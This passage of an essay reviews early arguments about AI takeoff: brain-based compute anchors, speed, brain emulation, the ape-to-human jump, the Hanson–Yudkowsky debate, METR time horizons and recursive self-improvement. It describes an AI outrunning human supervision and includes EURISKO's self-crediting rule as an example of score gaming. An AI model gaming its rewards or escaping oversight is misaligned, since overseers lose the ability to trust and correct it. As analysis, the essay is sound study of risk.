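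A critic replied that this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Earlier generations of GPT models each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, whereas GPT-5 probably used no more than ten times as much as GPT-4, and developers got much of the improvement from longer reasoning. The critic also objected to averaging the anchors. Averaging rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not when a guess has no connection with the thing being estimated. The worms' computation seems to have very little to do with how people became intelligent.

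The critic has a point about reasoning models, which did change how developers turn compute into ability. But events have not clearly vindicated or discredited the anchors. If methods became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2025, they improved by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would then be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is above the lifetime anchor but only about 1/800 of the short-horizon anchor. At 10.7-fold growth a year, the largest training runs would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor in about 2030.

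Models at this level can often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, but they have not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. If they have one before 2028, the lifetime anchor will have been the closest, though Cotra gave it only 5%. For now, its value as a guide to training is *undecided*. Either outcome would weaken the case for worry only slightly, because the argument that machines could surpass people and be hard to stop doesn't depend on when this happens.

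### Fast chips and slow neurons

The early writers' other argument from hardware was about speed rather than total computation. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, making them 10 million times slower than chips. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, while chips can communicate at the speed of light. He imagined that a copy of a human brain running 10,000 times as fast as the original could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

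The biology is about right. Yudkowsky mentions that a few kinds of neuron, such as some that bats use for echolocation, can fire 1,000 times a second, but most neurons fire well below their maximum. Under what neuroscientists call the "100-step rule", anything a brain does on the timescale of perception, such as recognising a face, must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast machine can imitate this by doing the same jobs in turn, but a slow machine with many parts often can't imitate a fast one, because some steps need the results of earlier steps. The claims that neurons are slow and that chips have a large advantage in sequential work are both *borne out*.

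But a chip does only a very small part of a thought in one tick of its clock. To produce one token, a language model has to run through all of its layers in order, and the chips must fetch a huge number of weights from memory for each layer. The model normally can't start on the next token until it has chosen the current one. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 tokens a second works through 10,000 layers a second. If one layer is roughly equivalent to one round of firing in the brain, which is a generous assumption, the model is 50 times as fast as neurons at their top rate.

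The speeds people see when they use these systems are also much closer to 50 than to 10 million. Leading models commonly write 50 to 200 tokens a second, or about 40 to 150 words. People speak two or three words a second and usually type less than one. Models can run much faster on special hardware, and in 2025 the chip company Cerebras ran one of OpenAI's smaller models at about 3,000 tokens a second. Models also read quickly because they can process all the words of a prompt together, whereas people read about three or four words a second.

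A model can take longer to finish a piece of work than its token speed suggests. At 100 tokens a second, a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers will take more than eight minutes, and some of that reasoning will be wasted. A model working as an agent also has to wait for programs to run and websites to load, and it gets results from a chemistry laboratory no sooner than a person would. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, but this helps most when the job divides easily into parts.

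Vinge's imprisoned machine thought a million times faster than people, and present models therefore don't match it. It isn't yet known whether later models will, and the ratio of clock speeds is a poor way to predict it. A much smaller speed advantage is enough to make supervision a practical worry. A model that writes 75 words a second produces 270,000 words in an hour, and a supervisor reading four words a second would need almost 19 hours to read them.

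### Copying a whole brain

Bostrom's fast reader was an example of *whole brain emulation*, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain on a computer. The idea appealed to the early writers because it seemed to avoid the hardest part of building a mind, which was developing a theory of intelligence. Engineers would still need to know how neurons affect one another.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out the main plan in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and scan them with microscopes powerful enough to show individual synapses. Software would trace the neurons through the images and work out how strongly each affects the others. A computer would then run the resulting model, connected to a real or simulated body.

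The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ FLOP a second for a model with simplified neurons, 10²² if it has to include the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, and 10⁴³ in the extreme case where it has to include every molecule. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022, so hardware no longer rules out the simplest version.

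Hanson took emulation the most seriously. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated people, most of them running about a thousand times faster than we do. He expected emulation to arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, probably within about a century. When he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in 20 years, they typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, getting all the way to human ability would take 200 to 400 years in total. Emulation, by contrast, seemed to need only better scanners, better models of cells and cheaper computers, all of which were improving steadily.

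Bostrom thought in 2014 that ordinary AI would more likely come before brain emulation. He also worried that neuroscientists working towards emulation might learn only enough for engineers to build a machine that used some of the brain's methods. The engineers would not understand what they had built, and the machine would not have a copy of anyone's values.

Brain mapping has since progressed a great deal. In 1986, biologists published the first nearly complete wiring diagram of an animal's nervous system, that of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. In 2024, the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses, along with recordings of activity in many of the same neurons. Nobody has yet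 mapped an entire mouse brain in this detail.

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Researchers at Harvard and Google have scanned a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images took up 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain of 1.5 million cubic millimetres would fill about two billion one-terabyte drives. Software would then have to trace every neuron accurately enough for the model to work.

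An emulation also needs more than a wiring diagram. Nearly four decades after the map of the roundworm's nervous system was published, nobody has built a simulation that reproduces everything the animal does. The map shows which neurons connect, but not the strength of every connection, how each cell responds to its inputs, or how chemicals released in the brain change those responses.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain from its wiring diagram, using very simple artificial neurons and predictions of which connections excite and which inhibit. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding. This supports Bostrom's early guess that a useful model could leave out much of a neuron's detail. However, the model had no body and couldn't learn, and predicting how one circuit responds falls far short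 of reproducing a fly.

Whether anyone can emulate a human brain is *undecided*. Emulation has been *made irrelevant* as a route to the first human-level AI by deep learning, which advanced far faster than Hanson had expected from questioning researchers. An emulation would at least begin with a particular person's memories and motives, unlike a network trained from random weights.

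## What the step from ape to human says about sudden jumps in ability

Some early writers also used the brain as evidence about how suddenly AI might improve. Chimpanzees and people have similar brains, yet only people have built cities and spacecraft. If a modest change in a brain can make that much difference, perhaps a modest change in a program can too, and an AI could go from unimpressive to overwhelming with little warning. Yudkowsky relied on this comparison more than anyone else, and it came up throughout his long dispute with Hanson.

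### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument has four steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly in size and design.
2. People are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
3. So a modest change to a mind can bring an enormous gain in power.
4. So AI may also gain a great deal of power from a modest change, and gain it suddenly.

In 2002 Yudkowsky estimated how much the brain grew over the five million years between *Australopithecus* and modern humans. The capacity of the skull tripled relative to body size, and the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps people plan, grew to twice the size expected in a primate with a brain as big as ours. That makes 3 × 2 = 6 times as much prefrontal cortex. Under the version of Moore's law he used, computing power doubles every 18 months. At that rate, chip makers could match the sixfold increase in log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6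 doublings, or about 3.9 years.

This shows how quickly engineers can enlarge a machine, but not how much more intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software than hardware. To gauge the gain from a larger mind, he used a different comparison: six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has "a tremendous advantage relative to six chimpanzees". He thought people solve hard problems in groups only because nobody can build one big human. An AI project might do better to put all its hardware into a single mind.

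By 2013 Yudkowsky was answering a more specific objection, that AI progress would soon stall because each gain would take exponentially more effort than the last. He replied with a comparison from the fossil record, which we can roughly date. *Australopithecus* appeared about 4.2 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 1.9 million and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, so the two steps took roughly 2.3 million and 1.6 million years. If the second step had taken ten times as long as the first, it would have lasted 23 million years.

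The calculation assumes that the two steps were about equally large and that selection for intelligence was about equally strong throughout. We can't determine the size of the steps from skulls and stone tools, and selection may well have become stronger, since intelligence helps an animal more when its rivals are intelligent too. But selection would have had to become more than ten times stronger to hide a tenfold increase in difficulty. The argument is therefore decent evidence against a very steep rise in difficulty, at least over the range that our ancestors covered.

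### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has done the most to test the claim about brains. She dissolves brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counts the nuclei in small samples and uses those counts to estimate the total. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion, with perhaps 6 or 7 billion in the cortex. People therefore have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees overall and about two and a half times as many in the cortex.

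She also found that brains scale differently in different groups of animals. In rodents, bigger brains have bigger neurons, so a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing about 35 kilograms. In primates, the density of neurons stays nearly constant as brain size increases, so a primate with 86 billion should have a brain about the size of ours. In this respect, the human brain is an ordinary primate brain scaled up.

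The extra doubling of the prefrontal cortex looks doubtful. In 2016, Mariana Gabi, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that about 8% of cortical neurons were in the prefrontal region, both in people and in the other primates they examined. In 2018, Chad Donahue and colleagues measured volume with brain scans and found that the region's share of grey matter was only about 1.2 times as large in people as in chimpanzees. Without the doubling, Yudkowsky's sixfold growth shrinks to threefold, which takes 2.4 years under Moore's law. This helps his argument because it makes the physical difference even smaller.

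So the first step holds for brain size and number of neurons. But neuron counts don't show how the neurons are wired. Yudkowsky thought that most of the difference between people and chimpanzees was in the brain's algorithms, and a small change in wiring could have had large effects without changing the count. The counts are equally consistent with the possibility that a bigger brain of the same general kind accounts for most of the difference. If so, the lesson for AI is that larger networks bring large gains, rather than that somebody might find a brilliant new design.

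A large brain also needs a lot of food. Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated in 2012 that an ancestor with a brain and body like ours would have had to eat for more than nine hours a day on a raw diet, and they suggested that cooking removed this limit. If a lack of food kept other apes' brains small, their size is not evidence that bigger brains are hard to design.

### The contribution of culture

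The second step compares a chimpanzee with a person who has inherited a great deal of knowledge. People with brains like ours foraged in small bands for most of the past 300,000 years and began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2002 that culture had accelerated "with essentially constant brainware", because knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge. A change in the brain may have made this possible, but most of the growth in human power came long afterwards.

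The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case for culture in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. Its members tried to live on nardoo, a fern that local people ate, but they didn't prepare it in the way that removes its toxins. Burke and Wills died in a place where people had lived for thousands of years. Their brains were no different from those of the local people, but they didn't know how to prepare the plant.

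In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues compared the species more directly by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right. On problems that required learning from someone else or understanding what they meant, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. The comparison is a little unfair to the chimpanzees, because the experimenters were human. Still, it suggests that young children are especially good at learning from others, rather than better at everything.

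If that is right, apes became human largely by crossing a threshold after which knowledge could accumulate from one generation to the next. A language model starts past that threshold because its training text contains much of that accumulated knowledge, which is a good reason not to expect the same jump again. But machines may have a threshold of their own. Yudkowsky expected AIs to share memories and skills directly, without putting them into words. A cook can pass on a recipe but not the skill that comes from practice, whereas a developer can take a trained network and copy everything it has learned within minutes. If many AIs could learn different things and combine what they learned, they might accumulate knowledge much faster than people ever did.

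### Design against accumulated knowledge

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, in person in 2011 and in further writings up to 2013. Both expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but they disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly design, which he called architecture. He argued that humans overtook animals that had been around for millions of years longer because humans had a better kind of mind. Hanson thought it was mostly accumulated "content", the facts, tools and habits that people have built up. He said that if some people were given a better mental design and left in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them.

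How sudden progress might be depends partly on how many insights AI still needs. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them important, separated the AI of the time from human level. A small team working on its own might find them, or the AI might find them itself, and then get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that most useful tools need thousands of small insights, which come from a large community of builders and users. An AI that depended on so many contributions would improve along with the rest of the economy.

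Their clearest test case was Cyc. Lenat had concluded from his program EURISKO that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. In 1984 he began a project to enter common knowledge by hand, as statements that a program could combine in chains of logic. A fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" became a link between a symbol for Bob and a symbol for engineers. Cyc eventually contained about 25 million such statements. Hanson admired its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected that serious AI projects would want to import it.

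Yudkowsky thought Cyc had almost no chance. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a meaningless string of letters and seeing what the system could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but nobody could tell from the strings that it knew about engineers, because only the reader had connected the names to real engineers. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. Modern language models work without Cyc, and Hanson's forecast for it is *refuted*.

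### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a reviewer on LessWrong went through the debate's roughly 700 pages and scored the predictions that events had since tested. For each prediction, the reviewer asked which debater's view made the outcome more surprising.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Which will come first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
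| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become more alike | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Will progress need huge amounts of compute? | No, algorithms matter far more | Yes | Hanson |
| Can a well-designed AI do without human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes | No | Unclear |

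The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, mainly because he was closer to right about compute. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously". That fairly describes how deep learning took off, since neural networks were decades old when researchers began training large ones on graphics chips.

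Readers disputed several of these judgments. On sharing, some pointed out that averaging the weights of two networks works mainly when both started from the same partly trained network, and that companies generally train new models without reusing old ones, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. On compute, one reader asked which would have helped more if sent back to 2008, modern chips or modern research papers. The papers might well have, since nobody then knew how to use so much computing power. Another reader thought that Hanson's view, taken seriously, implied that deep learning shouldn't work at all. Hanson expected engineers to enter knowledge by hand, so he would hardly have predicted that one network could learn it from raw text.

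The last objection is a good one. Hanson's general principle, that content and computing power matter most, held up well, but he was badly wrong about how machines would get the content. The compute question is also closer than the reviewer's score suggests, because the growth figures for effective compute show methods improving nearly as fast as hardware and spending have grown. Even so, nobody has come near human ability without vastly more computing power than Yudkowsky thought necessary, so his claim is *refuted* as a guide to how AI would develop.

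The question about human knowledge has a clearer answer now than it did in 2023. Yudkowsky claimed a victory in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any person without seeing any human games. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly on their own. Language models then seemed to support Hanson, because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. But developers now train these models further with reinforcement learning, and the resulting systems have proved theorems that no human could. AI has needed human knowledge to get started, as Hanson expected, but people haven't stayed ahead for long, which is nearer to what Yudkowsky expected.

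One reader was more critical of both men, suggesting that a prediction may have been too vague to deserve much credit if people still argue about how it turned out after its date has passed.

### What evolution selected for

Both men had treated human evolution as a test of what a better mind can do, but Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that the test is misleading. Natural selection among our ape ancestors did not strongly favour doing science, inventing technology or passing on knowledge, because these abilities were of little use to an ape. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them may therefore have been possible but not selected for. When circumstances changed and the abilities became useful, they improved very quickly.

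Suppose a breeder selects dogs for speed for a hundred years and then starts selecting them for herding. The first few generations may get much better at herding because nobody has yet taken the easy gains, but this doesn't show that dogs in general improve in leaps. A breeder who had cared about herding all along would have seen slower, steadier progress. Christiano thought AI developers were more like this second breeder, because they want useful systems and so take each easy improvement as soon as they find it. Just before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody should therefore have built one that is only slightly less powerful.

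Christiano also pointed out that people are better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved for, but not by nearly so much. One could reply that evolution always selects for reproductive success, and people have been extremely successful at reproducing. His answer was that selection does not favor traits for their future benefits, and that it acts mostly on individuals, who get only a small part of the group's benefit when they teach the next generation.

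This is probably the best reply to the ape argument, because it accepts the biology and explains why the gain was so sudden. But it doesn't mean there would be much time. By a "slow" takeoff, Christiano meant that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even that would be far faster than any growth on record. His reply also depends on developers training their systems for the abilities they want. Until 2024, they trained language models mainly to predict text and give answers people liked, rather than to solve hard problems. If developers changed what they selected for, AI might make the kind of leap that Christiano attributed to evolution.

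### Gains from scale

The early writers could not watch a machine grow from chimpanzee level to human level, but developers have since recorded what happens when they enlarge a network. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues measured how a model's error in predicting text depends on training compute. The error fell smoothly, in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the error by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89).

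A small fall in prediction error can still make a large difference to what a model can do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, such as certain kinds of arithmetic, that small models lacked and larger ones seemed to acquire abruptly. In response, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If a sum counts as right only when every digit is right, a model that gets steadily better at single digits will seem to learn addition all at once.

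The same arithmetic applies to longer jobs. Suppose a job has 50 independent steps, and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed 0.9⁵⁰ of the time, or about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds 8% of the time, and at 99%, 61%. These modest gains per step would turn a useless system into a useful one for someone who cared only about finished jobs.

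We can also make a crude comparison with Yudkowsky's sixfold growth. A network with six times as many weights, trained on six times as much text, needs about 6 × 6 = 36 times as much compute. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-3, from 2020, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and that of GPT-4 at nearly 70 times as much. Developers therefore scaled up somewhat more in three years than he described. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3, but the gap between them was smaller than the gap between people and chimpanzees.

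### METR's measured task lengths

Prediction error is hard to relate to practical work, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

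A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than they do. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for capable newcomers, who take longer than someone already familiar with the project.

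AI time horizons, meaning the length of tasks that models can complete, have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. He wrote that progress was faster than before but "didn't involve any very large jumps".

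The next surprise was that progress was faster than expected. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR by then, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. That 12-hour measurement was very uncertain, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November, after METR had added longer tasks, leading models could finish ones that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth in a year.

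The trend holds up fairly well when other people redo the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons are less certain, because a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

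But each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step for a machine. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. More generally, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. The same progress can therefore look sudden on one scale and gradual on another, and neither scale is the true one.

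The closest thing to a jump came with the reasoning models of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

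Around the same time, developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning for problems with answers that a computer can check. This changed what they selected for, and the abilities they now rewarded improved quickly. Christiano's account of human evolution predicts this pattern, but he had not expected it to happen to AI development as a whole. The step was much smaller than the one from ape to human. AI's growing role in AI research may now be adding to the speed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that abilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

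### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky had another reason to expect surprises. In a 2008 paper on AI risk, he called a village idiot and Einstein "nearly indistinguishable points on the scale of minds-in-general", though people think of them as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. His calculation about eyes was meant to show why members of one species, like these two, share nearly all of their mental machinery. An AI improving at a steady rate would therefore spend a long time below the human range, seeming stupid to everyone, and then pass through it quickly. It would seem to jump because people are used to comparing themselves only with one another.

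AI's progress in mathematics has gone much as he predicted. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 7% of them. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% in 2024, so AI went from just above the student to above the medallist in little more than two years. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in 2025 and perfect scores in July 2026, as AFP reported. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, followed in November 2026.

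ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out by trying things, shows an even faster change. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard test setup, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

In chess, by contrast, a program called Mac Hack entered human tournaments in 1967 and played like a modest club player, but another 30 years passed before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. This is hard to explain if the human range is so narrow. A grandmaster has the same mental machinery as a beginner but will win every time, mostly because of knowledge and practice, which is Hanson's point about content again. The range can be wide or narrow depending on the skill and on how fast the machines are improving.

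Present models also remain below human level on some tasks. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing new tests of AI ability for METR to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best new models were "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier all models had been clearly below it.

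The gap is large in everyday work too. Faisal describes an estimate by the investor Ramez Naam, who used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI on real tasks. Naam put the horizon for an 80% chance of success at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. Yudkowsky's forecast of a rapid crossing is therefore *borne out* for work whose answers a computer can check, and *undecided* for work that depends on judgement.

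### Smooth curves and fast crossings

Smooth progress can still produce changes that look sudden. If a time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows from one hour to a 40-hour week in log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months. Even at the older rate of one doubling every seven months, this takes only about three years. METR's chart would show no leap, but an employer would see AI go from helping with small chores to being able to take over a week's project.

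The ape argument's last step, that a modest change could make an AI suddenly far more powerful, is *undecided*. No new model has been as far above the one before it as people are above chimpanzees, and Christiano gave a good reason to think the human case was unusual. But the argument was mostly about machines more capable than any people had built, so steady progress up to now doesn't rule out a later jump.

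The premise that machines could surpass people quickly doesn't depend on such a jump. Steady exponential growth can also take them past people within a few years, which is less time than governments often take to pass and enforce a law. It does give more warning than a breakthrough made in private would, but mainly to people who follow the trend. Someone who checks once a year whether an AI can do a particular job may see it fail several years in a row and then find, the next year, that it does the job better than anyone they could hire.

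## Machines that improve themselves

AI has improved fairly steadily so far, and people have done most of the research. If AI systems take over the research, each generation could develop the next one faster. I. J. Good described this possibility in 1965, and it became the early writers' main reason for expecting machines to far surpass people within a short time.

### Good's argument

The argument takes up only a few lines of Good's essay. It has five steps:

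1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

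I. J. Good thought that clever people often overlooked the possibility of machines improving themselves. He cited B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that nobody needed a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good also discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognisable. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion. Good estimated that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, but admitted that its value might be negative.

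The first three steps are hard to dispute, because they follow almost directly from the definition. The trouble comes between the fourth and the fifth. Each machine might design a better successor and yet improve on itself by less than its own designer did, so that progress fades out. Suppose that every improvement makes possible further improvements worth a fraction *k* of its own size. An improvement of size 1 then leads to a total of

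1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2, and if *k* is 0.9, it is 10. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

Yudkowsky made this point in a 2008 paper on AI risk by comparing a self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team slowly withdrew a control rod until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the radiation began to double every two minutes. The reaction would have died away if that average had been just below 1. Similarly, a small difference in ability might separate an AI that soon runs out of improvements from one that doesn't. Good gave no reason to think that machines would be above the threshold. Later writers looked for a reason in the peculiarities of the human mind.

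### What people cannot do to their own brains

Human intelligence has existed for a long time without causing an intelligence explosion, so anyone who expects one from machines has to explain the difference. The usual explanation was that people can't access the machinery they think with. In 2002 Yudkowsky gave the example of remembering a birthday party without any awareness of how the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stored the memory. We notice only the highest levels of what our minds do, and we can't rewrite the lower ones.

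The claim that people can neither inspect nor redesign their own brains is *borne out*. Psychologists have found that introspection is unreliable even about fairly simple decisions. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the stockings' quality, and nobody mentioned the position.

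Yudkowsky also argued that natural selection keeps a change only if it is useful straight away, so it rarely produces designs that need several new parts at once. A programmer can plan all the parts and add them at the same time. He further argued that most of the machinery in a human mind evolved before general intelligence existed, so intelligence did not help build it. An AI's intelligence, however primitive, could help build the rest of the AI from the start.

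He distinguished weak from strong self-improvement. In a *weakly* self-improving process, the results get better, and some make further results easier to get, but whatever produces them stays the same. In natural selection, for example, some adaptations open the way to others, but the basic process of mutation and selection has hardly changed. Similarly, in human culture, science and writing help people make discoveries, but people still make them with brains like those of our ancestors ten thousand years ago. In a *strongly* self-improving process, the source of the discoveries also gets better. The clearest case would be an AI that used its intelligence to redesign its own intelligence.

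This is a good reason to expect that machines could modify themselves in ways people can't. But that ability is useful only to a machine that knows what to change. Surgeons have operated on living brains for more than a century and still can't make a patient more intelligent. The argument therefore depended mostly on the further assumption that an AI would understand its own design.

### Seed AI

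Yudkowsky tried to design an AI that would satisfy that assumption. He used the term *seed AI* for an AI designed to understand and rewrite itself. Its programmers would build it from parts with known functions, so that it could make sense of its own design. He also wanted to give it a sense for code comparable to human vision. People find code difficult partly because we did not evolve to perceive it, and he thought an AI with the right sense might become a good programmer while still rather stupid in other ways.

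He thought a young AI left to improve itself would stall almost at once, so a simple program couldn't grow into a mind just by rewriting itself. In his account, programmers do nearly all the work in the first stage, and the AI at most tidies up small pieces of its own code. In the middle stage, the AI contributes real improvements, but people still supply much of the insight. In the last stage, the AI does most of the work, and each of its improvements leads to enough new ones to keep the process going. Bostrom later used the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own efforts become the main cause of its improvement.

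Good also wrote that until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual feats would perhaps come from people and machines working in very close partnership. The machine would calculate faster and more accurately, and the person would supply the imagination. He added that much of what looks like imagination to an amateur chess player is routine to a master, so a machine might take over more of the imaginative work than people expected.

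### EURISKO

The early writers could point to one real program, EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. An earlier program, AM, had rediscovered some elementary mathematics by applying rules of thumb to simple concepts, but it eventually stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat concluded that AM needed new rules to suit its new concepts, so he designed EURISKO to store its rules in the same form as the concepts they worked on, which allowed rules to change other rules. One rule was to create more specialised versions of any procedure that was only occasionally useful, and EURISKO could apply that rule to the rule itself.

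EURISKO's most famous success came in a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships within a budget of a trillion credits. In 1981 Lenat had the program simulate battles night after night, and in the mornings he looked through its designs and threw out the bad ideas. It produced an odd fleet made up mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships, and he won the American championship with it. The organisers changed the rules, and he won again in 1982. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and EURISKO the rest.

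EURISKO's changes to its own rules did not always help. One new rule got a very high score because it looked for valuable discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program also slowed down eventually, as AM had. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that its improvements hadn't led to enough further improvements, so *k* was below 1. Lenat and his colleague John Seely Brown had offered an explanation in 1984. AM's concepts were very short programs in a language well suited to mathematics, so a small random change to one often produced another meaningful concept. The rules of thumb were longer and more complicated, and a small change usually ruined them.

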